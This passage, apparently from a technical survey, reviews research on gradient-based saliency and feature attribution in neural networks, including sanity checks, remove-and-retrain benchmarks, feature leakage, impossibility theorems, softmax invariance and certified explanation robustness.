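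Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64-by-64-pixel images in which block shapes determined the class. In some tests they smoothed the background noise, which correlates neighbouring pixels and so creates suppressors. They measured how far each map's importance was from the correct pixels and how much of it fell on wrong ones. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods, including integrated gradients and the plain gradient, on an XOR task and when the shapes moved and rotated. However, with moving shapes and smoothed noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better. Those detectors failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges, while PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions fairly well.

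The results are promising, but the researchers tuned every method's settings on validation images for which they knew the correct pixels. Someone explaining a real model doesn't know the correct pixels, so they can't tune important settings such as the neighbourhood width this way. PatternLocal also needs training examples similar to the input, with corresponding parts in the same places. That is realistic for medical scans taken from a standard angle, but not for ordinary photographs.

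### The case for scoring suppressors

The model x₁ − x₂ does depend on x₂. If the recorded value of x₂ rises by 1 while x₁ stays the same, the output falls by 1. If a faulty second sensor reads 5 too high, every output will be 5 too low. An engineer who relied on the covariance score of zero would have no reason to check that sensor.

Janzing and colleagues give this view a causal basis. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, and distinguish the number fed into the program from the real-world property it records. Because one can change the number without changing the property, measuring the number's effect on the output doesn't require knowing how the features are related outside the computer.

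They also object that scores based on correlations can assign importance to a feature the model ignores, as happened with body mass index in the study by Chen and colleagues. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model outputs x₁. When both are 1, Shapley values that keep the correlation give x₂ a score of 0.25.

The table adds a third sensor to the earlier example. This sensor records the signal with some unrelated noise, and the model doesn't use it. The variances of s and d are both 1.

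| Feature | Slope | Covariance with output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = s + d | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = d | −1 | 0 |
| x₃ = s + other noise | 0 | 1 |

An engineer deciding which sensor to unplug needs the slopes, because unplugging x₂ would make the predictions much worse and unplugging x₃ would not change them. If the goal is instead to find signs of s in the inputs, the covariances are the right measure.

Chen and colleagues think that most uses of attribution are like the engineer's, since the aim is to explain the model itself. They grant that scores that respect correlations can reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers left out. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses. Yet the disagreement continues, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes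 the choice between the two versions of the Shapley value as a source of controversy.

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "changing x₂". Haufe and colleagues point out that in an example like this, changing the suppressor in the real world wouldn't affect the output. If the interference rises by 1, both sensors rise by 1 and their difference stays the same. If only the recorded value of x₂ rises, the output changes, and the gradient correctly describes that change. In the medical example, a clerk who enters the wrong sex may cause a wrong diagnosis, even though the model doesn't diagnose the disease more often in one sex than in the other.

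## What have experiments found about how well gradients pick out important features?

Barez and colleagues point out that different attribution methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. For most trained networks nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers test the methods indirectly. They scramble the network's weights, delete the highest-scoring features, retrain networks without them, or build tasks in which they know which features matter. Plain gradients do well on some of these tests and badly on others, partly because the tests measure different things.

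### Scrambling the network

An attribution that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new map with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

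Two of the methods they tested are related to the plain gradient. Guided Backprop sets negative values to zero whenever the gradient passes back through a ReLU unit, which makes the maps look cleaner. GradCAM uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, so its maps are coarser.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed almost the same after every layer had random weights. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

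The signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the ranking by absolute value stayed similar and the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the picture stays visible whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

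Passing these tests is a low bar. A method that gave each pixel a random number computed from the weights would pass too.

A saliency method fails a sanity check if its maps for a trained and an untrained network look alike, but this can happen even when the method does depend on the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when an image contains only a digit on a black background, the correct map marks the digit. An untrained network's map may mark it too, since there is nothing else to mark, so the two maps look alike because of the task.

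Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which an image could contain more than one object. For example, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backprop gave different maps for the two networks and for an untrained one, and each trained network's map marked the correct object. The plain gradient did the same. The evidence is example maps rather than a score, but it shows that Guided Backprop's failure depends on the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the test that randomises from the output layer down.

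### Deleting pixels and retraining

As Sundararajan and colleagues warned, deleting pixels may lower a network's score simply because the altered images look unnatural.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect is. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

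Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this finding. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked fraction, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy in the new network indicates a better ranking.

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They deliberately ranked the features in reverse order of importance, so the 12 useless ones came first. Without retraining, deleting the top-ranked features quickly lowered accuracy, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

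They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three sets of photographs, and also ran the reverse test, which keeps only the top-ranked pixels. The table shows average accuracy over five networks for ImageNet and for Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs on which accuracy was 66.7% with unaltered images. If a ranking is good, accuracy should be low when its top pixels are removed and high when they are kept. The second column gives the result of the weight-scrambling test by Adebayo and colleagues.

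| Ranking | Map changes with random weights? | ImageNet: top 90% removed | ImageNet: top 10% kept | Birdsnap: top 90% removed | Birdsnap: top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 63.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 37.2% |
| Edge detector | No | 65.9% | 65.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Plain gradient | Yes | 66.8% | 67.6% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Integrated gradients | Signs only | 68.2% | 70.4% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
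| Guided Backprop | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 59.8% | 62.6% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | – | 11.1% | 63.3% | 12.4% | 55.3% |

When the top-ranked pixels were removed, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, did worse still on Birdsnap, where removing 90% of the pixels left accuracy at 65.0%, almost the same as for intact photographs. Hooker and colleagues note that people often prefer these averaged maps because they look less noisy, but a map's appearance is evidently a poor guide to how well it ranks pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, did far better than a random ranking.

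The plain gradient looks better in the "kept" columns. On Birdsnap, keeping only its top tenth of pixels gave an accuracy of 57.5%, about 20 points higher than keeping a random tenth. The results probably differ because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed gradient. This puts the most positive slopes at the top and the most negative ones, which can be just as large in magnitude, at the bottom. Removing the top 90% therefore leaves the pixels with the most negative slopes, and a new network can learn a lot from them.

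When the researchers ranked features by squared gradients, which ignores the sign, the ranking was slightly better than random. The well-known finding that gradients are no better than chance therefore applies to signed gradients, not to gradient magnitude.

### Why a method can pass one test and fail the other

The plain gradient passes the randomisation test that Guided Backprop fails, but both do worse than a random choice of pixels in ROAR. These results are compatible because the randomisation test shows whether a map depends on the network, while ROAR measures how much a new network can learn about the true label from the pixels that remain, which is closer to informativeness than to influence.

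Retraining also hides the importance of a feature that has an exact copy, as in the earlier example from Raskutti and colleagues. The new network can use the copy instead, so ROAR scores the feature as useless even if the original network relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore remove pixels in several steps, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone. Redundancy is common in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

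### Blurred maps score better

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing 90% of each image from a set of bird photographs, without using the network to choose what to remove. Removing random pixels left an accuracy of 62%, but removing one random rectangle left 5%. This is because the scattered pixels that remain still give a rough picture of the bird, while a rectangle can hide it entirely.

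Blurring a method's maps might then be enough to improve its score, because it makes the removed pixels clump together. Song and colleagues tested this with nine kinds of map on three data sets, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some of the differences were small. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce other distortions in ROAR.

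Blurring can't add information about the network, because the filter's only input is the map. Song and colleagues give a two-pixel example in which discarding all information about the network improves the ROAR score. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. An attribution method ranks the first pixel higher for some models and the second higher for others. If we replace every map with one that ranks the first pixel higher, ROAR always removes the pixel that determines the label. The score is then perfect, even though the map is the same for every model.

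Even without added blurring, smoother maps scored better. A measure of the maps' roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps made it perform as well as the two best methods.

Much of SmoothGrad-Squared's success probably comes from the shape of the regions it removes. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels. Its advantage also disappeared in the reverse test, where networks on both data sets in the table learned less from its top tenth of pixels than from the plain gradient's.

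### DiffROAR

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, which avoids the problem with signs. They also argued that testing a ranking requires comparing the top-ranked pixels with the bottom-ranked ones, not just removing the top-ranked ones.

DiffROAR evaluates a ranking of pixels by training two new networks, one on images that show only the top-ranked k% of pixels and the other on images that show only the bottom-ranked k%. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average. When pixels are ranked by gradient magnitude, a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for predicting the label than those with the largest.

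The researchers applied DiffROAR to standard networks and to robust ones, averaging over five runs for each value of k.

| Data set | Network | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive for every k below 100% | Positive, and clearly higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
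| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |

On SVHN, with 10% of pixels shown, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard one. Training a network to withstand larger input changes raised its score further on all four data sets. The results were similar when Shah and colleagues used the gradient of the loss instead of the logit.

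The negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are worse than any result for squared gradients in ROAR. Because they come from the more realistic image tasks, they give serious reason to doubt that a standard network's gradient sizes show which pixels are informative. However, the DiffROAR score also depends on what a new network can learn from a partly hidden image. If the largest gradients cluster together more than the smallest ones, the top-ranked pixels will show less of the image, and the score will fall for that reason alone. Song and colleagues didn't test DiffROAR for this effect.

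### A digit and a decoy

To avoid relying on retraining, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a data set in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines, which is the same for both classes.

Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their answers, so the networks were using the digit. But the standard networks' gradients marked both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients marked only the digit.

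Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient at one image was highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a second version of the data set with the digit always on top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and not the line pattern, as expected if feature leakage was the cause.

Random positions don't always cause visible leakage. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random order. Only one photograph in each pair determined the label, and the gradient maps they show for a standard ResNet-18 trained on this task marked only that photograph. They give no overall score, and their network was right only about 77% of the time, so the examples don't show how common leakage is. Plain gradients also did better than a random map in Katakam's test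 with a moving shape.

### The theorem on feature leakage

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. Each input has d blocks of numbers, all containing a little random noise. One block also contains a fixed pattern, multiplied by +1 for one class and −1 for the other. This block is chosen at random from the first half of the input, so the second half never contains the pattern.

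The theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer and an unlimited number of units. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent converges on such a network, the result is a maximum-margin classifier, which makes the lowest score for the correct class across the data as high as possible for weights of a given size. Shah and colleagues prove that, for low enough noise, there is a maximum-margin classifier with these properties at every input:

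- The gradient has the same nonzero length on every block in the first half.
- The gradient is zero on every block in the second half.

The gradient therefore identifies the blocks where the pattern could appear, but not which of them contains it. The theorem doesn't show that training must find this classifier, since others might have the same margin. But when the researchers trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on a noiseless version with ten blocks of one number each, its gradients behaved as the theorem describes. In a robust network of the same design, the gradients marked only the block with the pattern.

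For example, suppose a linear model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ receives an input with x₃ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. All five slopes are 1, although only x₃ contributes to the output. The slopes are correct, because raising x₁ from 0 to 0.1 would raise f by 0.1, but they don't identify which feature produced this output. Gradient times input does identify it here, giving 1 to x₃ and 0 to the rest. It might not work on BlockMNIST, where the line pattern also contains nonzero pixels.

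The same distinction helps explain how a network can have large gradients on the line pattern and still predict the same class when the pattern is removed. Changing those pixels may alter the logits without changing which class has the highest logit.

### Impossibility theorems

Methods that start from a baseline measure something different from the plain gradient, which limits what we can learn from them about small changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove such limits for every method that is both complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

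A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output at the input minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear, in the sense the theorems use, if, for a model that is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the same score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorems don't apply to it.

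A model f with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows the problem. Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), regardless of the values f takes between 0 and 1. Each model below has one or two straight pieces, and the last piece continues past 1.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Complete score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
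| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Models A and B have the same score, but raising the feature slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. Models A and C give the same output whenever the feature is at least 0.5, but C's score is zero. The score therefore doesn't show whether the output will rise, fall or stay the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any input. For any behaviour as one feature moves within a small range, and any score for that feature, there is a model that has both. This holds if the baseline extends beyond the range and the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do. If someone uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, their chances of recognising each one add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than flipping a coin.

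This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores are usually uninformative. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple class of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, any complete and linear score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models.

The plain gradient does better on questions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can perfectly separate models that are nearly flat in a feature from steeper ones, if the change is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model, because a model could be flat at the input and turn steep partway through any fixed step. No single step size works for every model unless something limits how fast the slopes change. Their proposition, as printed, omits this condition.

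### Do the theorems matter in practice?

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested the methods on real data. They trained ten networks on each of five tables, including wine, credit and chess data, and on each of three sets of small images. For a given input, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They checked if the attribution predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

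SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

The last result is surprising, because the gradient should work best when a single pixel changes slightly. Changes of 1% to 50% of the range gave similar results, while even smaller ones left the output unchanged because of rounding errors. Single pixels apparently had very little effect on these networks, which makes the task hard and less relevant to questions about larger parts of an image. The researchers also tested only ten pixels at a time to save computation. Even so, the experiment doesn't support using a saliency map to judge the importance of individual pixels.

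Their alternative is to run the model on many changed inputs. We can use a Lipschitz constant to calculate how many runs are needed. Suppose the slope never exceeds 1 and we want to detect a shift of 0.01 in the output as a feature moves across a range of 0.05. If the shift peaks well inside the range, the output must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least 0.02 wide, or 40% of the range. Five random runs then have a 92% chance of finding a difference. With ten features moving together, this takes about 20,000 runs, so the approach soon becomes impractical for groups of pixels.

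### Searching instead of using gradients

In the deletion tests by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, gradients picked out important features far better than chance for text-only language models. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. They divided each image into small regions and looked for the ones that supported an answer.

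The main comparison is an insertion test, which starts with a blank image, adds regions in order of importance, and averages the model's confidence in the target answer across the steps. A greedy search chooses the order by trying every remaining region at each step and adding the one that raises the confidence most, which takes about 4,000 runs of the model per image.

In one set of tests, the aim was to find the image regions that supported the correct answer to questions the models had answered wrongly. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, greedy search scored 0.81, while LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, which don't search, each scored 0.37. IGOS++ uses integrated gradients to optimise its map, so this compares greedy search with a refined gradient method rather than the plain gradient.

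The comparison strongly favours the search, because the search chooses regions by nearly the same number that the test measures. The comparison does show that, by this measure, much better orderings exist than the other two methods find.

Gu and colleagues also used a faster search to find a single small set of regions for each image. Showing the model only those regions corrected 94% of 270 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96% of 300 by LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The methods that don't search corrected about 70%, even with many sets of regions to try for each image. This result is useful for repairing answers but less convincing as an explanation, because a region that produces the right answer when shown alone may have had little effect on the model's answer to the whole image.

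## Can networks that behave alike have different gradients?

Two networks can assign the same probabilities to every input and still have different saliency maps, because a saliency map usually comes from a single logit, while the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Networks that agree only on the predicted class can differ even more.

### Adding the same function to every logit

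The formula that turns logits into probabilities, called softmax, is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …),

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(t), which cancels. As Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, point out, t can vary with the input as long as it is the same for every class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, draw the consequence for saliency maps: each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of t, which can be anything.

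The table shows three two-class networks that give identical probabilities at every input. The last column is for the input (1, 1).

| Added to both logits | Logit of A | Logit of B | Gradient of A's logit | Gradient of the logit difference | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2x₁ | x₂ | (2, 0) | (2, −1) | 0.73 |
| 10x₂ | 2x₁ + 10x₂ | 11x₂ | (2, 10) | (2, −1) | 0.73 |
| −2x₁ | 0 | x₂ − 2x₁ | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 0.73 |

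Going by the gradient of A's logit, only x₁ matters in the first network, x₂ matters five times as much as x₁ in the second, and neither matters in the third. The gradient of the logit difference is the same in all three, and so is the gradient of A's probability, which is (0.39, −0.20) at (1, 1).

The same holds with more classes. The gradient of the log-probability of class i is the gradient of logit i minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Adding t to every logit adds the gradient of t to both terms, so it cancels.

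The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favour one of these networks over another, though a penalty on large weights might. The problem affects the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues and the Semantic Scope for language models, because both use a single logit. Using a logit difference or the probability avoids the problem, but the probability's gradient is often close to zero when the network is confident.

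Two networks that agree only on the labels can have unrelated gradients, even for the logit difference. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any two-class classifier and almost any choice of gradient, there is another classifier that gives the same labels and has the chosen gradient outside a thin strip around the decision boundary. Suppose the label is A when x₁ is positive and B when it is negative. One network's logit difference is x₁, with gradient (1, 0). Another's is sin(x₂) + 2 on the A side and sin(x₂) − 2 on the B side, with a steep rise between them inside the strip. Outside the strip, the second network's gradient is (0, cos x₂), which gives x₁ no importance although x₁ alone determines the label. That gradient still correctly describes the second network's confidence, which varies with x₂.

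### Do logit gradients describe the data?

Saliency maps often mark the object, which is puzzling if logit gradients can be anything. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also model the data. When the classes are equally common, one can treat exp(zᵢ) as proportional to the density of class i, meaning how common each input is within that class. The gradient of zᵢ then points towards inputs more typical of the class.

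For example, suppose a feature x is normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 1 in class A and mean −1 in class B. Apart from a shared constant, the log-densities are −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2. They differ by 2x, as do the simpler logits x and −x, so using either pair as logits gives the same class probabilities. At x = 3, however, A's log-density has a slope of −2, while its simpler logit has a slope of 1. Raising x from there makes the input less typical of class A, even though it also makes class A more probable.

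Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that saliency maps look sensible because the density implied by a network's logits resembles the true one. To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which fits the gradient of a model's log-density to that of the data. It does so without knowing the true density, by minimising the average over the data of

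(sum of the logit's second derivatives) + ½ × (length of the logit's gradient)².

This pushes the logit to be flat at each training image and to fall away around it, like the top of a hill. An "anti-score-matching" version rewarded large second derivatives instead, and another version only penalised the size of the gradient.

To judge the implied densities, the researchers started from random inputs and repeatedly followed the gradient of a class's logit. A separately trained classifier then predicted the class of the resulting images.

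| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They then replaced the pixels with the lowest saliency and measured how much accuracy each network kept. The networks with score matching or a gradient penalty kept the most, and the anti-score-matching network kept the least. Since the first two might be less sensitive to missing pixels, the researchers also used each network's map to choose which pixels to replace in the standard network's input. The standard network kept more accuracy with the maps from those two networks than with its own.

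These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show whether a better density or a smaller gradient is responsible. Score matching also penalises gradient size, and the simple penalty did better at generating images without modelling the data. The standard network also assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its logits are a poor model of the data in at least that respect. If another network's gradients identify a network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients do, the test is probably measuring where the object is more than what is specific to that network.

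Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain a classifier. They also recommend that deletion tests record changes in probability or accuracy, because a change in one logit has the same ambiguity as its gradient.

### Directions that the data do not fill

Suppose the features x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The models x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ then give the same output on all the training data, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10). The data determine the effect of raising both features together, which is 1 in every model, but not the effect of raising one alone.

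Images have many directions in which the data vary little or not at all. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 images account for 90% of the variance. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 86 of 784 directions do.

They prove that training leaves large slopes in the unfilled directions of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to a unit's weights, so it can't alter the part of the weights at right angles to all those inputs. That part keeps its random starting value. With high probability, the gradient's length in the unfilled directions is at least

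√(share of units that are on × share of directions that are unfilled / 2).

If half the units are on and the data leave 90% of the directions unfilled, this is about 0.47. The proof simplifies real image networks by assuming that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and that only the first layer's weights change. Starting from smaller weights, or shrinking the weights during training, reduces these slopes.

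One remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which the data varies. In the example with equal features, this turns all three gradients into (0.5, 0.5), but it also hides which of the two features each model uses. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes training for this with a penalty on the distance between a network's gradient and its projection onto these directions. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) shows that gradients lie along these directions exactly when the model is robust to changes that move inputs off the data.

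Ordinary retraining can also change the gradients a great deal. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of several tabular datasets, varying only the random seed. They compared the saliency maps of 24 of them by measuring overlap, the share of the five highest-scoring features that two maps have in common.

| Data set | Cases on which any of the 24 networks disagreed | Overlap, same case in different networks | Overlap, different cases in the same network |
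|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Adult income | 9% | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Seizures | 6% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin dose | 10% | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8% | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The German credit networks often made different predictions, so their gradients could be expected to differ. The seizure networks are a better example of networks that behave alike but have different gradients. They were about 97.5% accurate and rarely made different predictions, but two networks' maps of the same case had no more in common than maps of two different cases. The maps were much more consistent on the income data. Averaging the maps of several networks made them more alike on every data set, but an averaged map no longer explains any single network.

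### Small changes to the input

A saliency map can also change when the network stays the same but the input changes slightly. Someone can deliberately alter either the network or the input to make the explanation misleading without changing the model's answers.

Even random noise can greatly change which pixels score as most important. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The network's labels stayed the same, but the importance maps from before and after the change shared, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. This was true of the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

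The maps look more alike than the figure suggests. Two random choices of 1,000 pixels from about 50,000 would share only 2% on average, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Rankings also exaggerate small differences. The gradient of x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), so x₁ ranks first at (1, 1.01) and x₂ ranks first at (1.01, 1), although the gradient hardly changes.

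For a small step δ in the input, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a network with many inputs, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient. This fits with Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that saliency maps of the much smaller CIFAR-10 images were more stable. They stress that the saliency map is correct both before and after noise is added, because the network's sensitivity differs between the two inputs.

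### Shifting every input by a constant

An explanation can also change when the network and its inputs change in ways that cancel out. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks that classify handwritten digits. One took brightness values from 0 to 1, the other from −1 to 0. A first-layer unit computes w · x + b, where x is the input, w is the unit's weights and b is a constant. Adding m to every input and subtracting w · m from b leaves the unit's value unchanged, so the two networks had the same weights, outputs and gradients.

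Gradient times input did change, because the zero point moved. A pixel with a slope of 2 and a brightness of 0.9 scores 1.8 on the first scale but −0.2 on the second. Both scores correctly measure the effect of setting the pixel to zero, which means black on the first scale and white on the second, though Kindermans and colleagues call the method unreliable because its scores change. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when its baseline was black on each scale, and different maps when its baseline was zero on both.

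### The Lipschitz constant of an explanation

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, measure the stability of an attribution method by the method's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in its scores to the change in the input. For the plain gradient, this constant limits how fast the gradient changes, while the network's Lipschitz constant limits how large the gradient is, so one constant can be small when the other is large.

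| Function | Lipschitz constant of the function | Lipschitz constant of its gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100x | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01 sin(1000x) | 10 | 10,000 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | None, because the slope jumps |

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that a limit on the size of the Hessian also limits how fast the gradient can change. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links this curvature to training and finds that networks whose loss is flatter around their final weights have more stable gradient maps.

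Integrated gradients scores can also jump, even though the method averages many slopes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) notes that the scores may have no Lipschitz constant for a ReLU network. Take ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0). At (1, 0.999) the unit is on along the whole path, so the scores are 1 and −0.999. At (0.999, 1) the unit is off along the whole path, so both scores are 0, although the outputs at the two points differ by only 0.001.

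SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, has a finite Lipschitz constant if the network does. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives this constant as G/(2σ), where G is the greatest length of the network's gradient and σ is the noise level, but this is slightly too small. For the function |x|, G is 1 and the smoothed slope changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero. In general, 0.8G/σ is a valid limit, so a bound on the network's gradient also bounds how quickly the smoothed map can change. Stability alone doesn't show that a map is a good explanation, since a map that is the same for every input has a constant of zero.

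### Certified explanations

A certified explanation comes with a proof that no input in a stated region can change it by more than a stated amount. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, obtain one by computing a box that contains every gradient reachable from a set of inputs. They let each feature vary by up to ε and use interval propagation to find a range for each unit. They then run backpropagation with ranges in place of numbers, which gives lower and upper bounds on the slope for each feature. The calculation takes about as long as four forward passes.

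The small network from earlier, f = 3 ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂), has the gradient (6, 3) at (1, 1). If each feature can vary by up to 0.1, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the box contains only (6, 3). If each can vary by up to 0.6, the second unit may switch on. The slope for x₁ then lies between 5 and 6, and the slope for x₂ between 3 and 6. The only gradients that occur are (6, 3) and (5, 6), so the box is larger than necessary, but it correctly shows that the ranking of the features could change.

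To prove that an explanation is stable, the method finds the point in the box that is farthest from the original gradient and checks that this distance is small enough. The same calculation can cover small changes to the network's weights.

Boxes for ordinary networks are usually too wide to prove anything, so Wicker and colleagues add the sum of the box's widths to the training loss. A width of zero means the network is linear throughout the region. The penalty uses absolute widths, so training can also lower it by shrinking all the gradients.

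They tested the method on six data sets. For two tables of financial data, they asked whether small changes to a person's features could push gender into the top five features of the explanation. Only networks trained with the penalty gave useful guarantees that this couldn't happen, and their accuracy did not fall. On images, the guarantees came at a price:

- For handwritten digits, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for every 0.01 added to the ε used in training.
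- For chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, it fell by 3 and 5 points.
- For blood cells, it fell by 20 points, while the share of images with a certified explanation rose from 0% to 73%.

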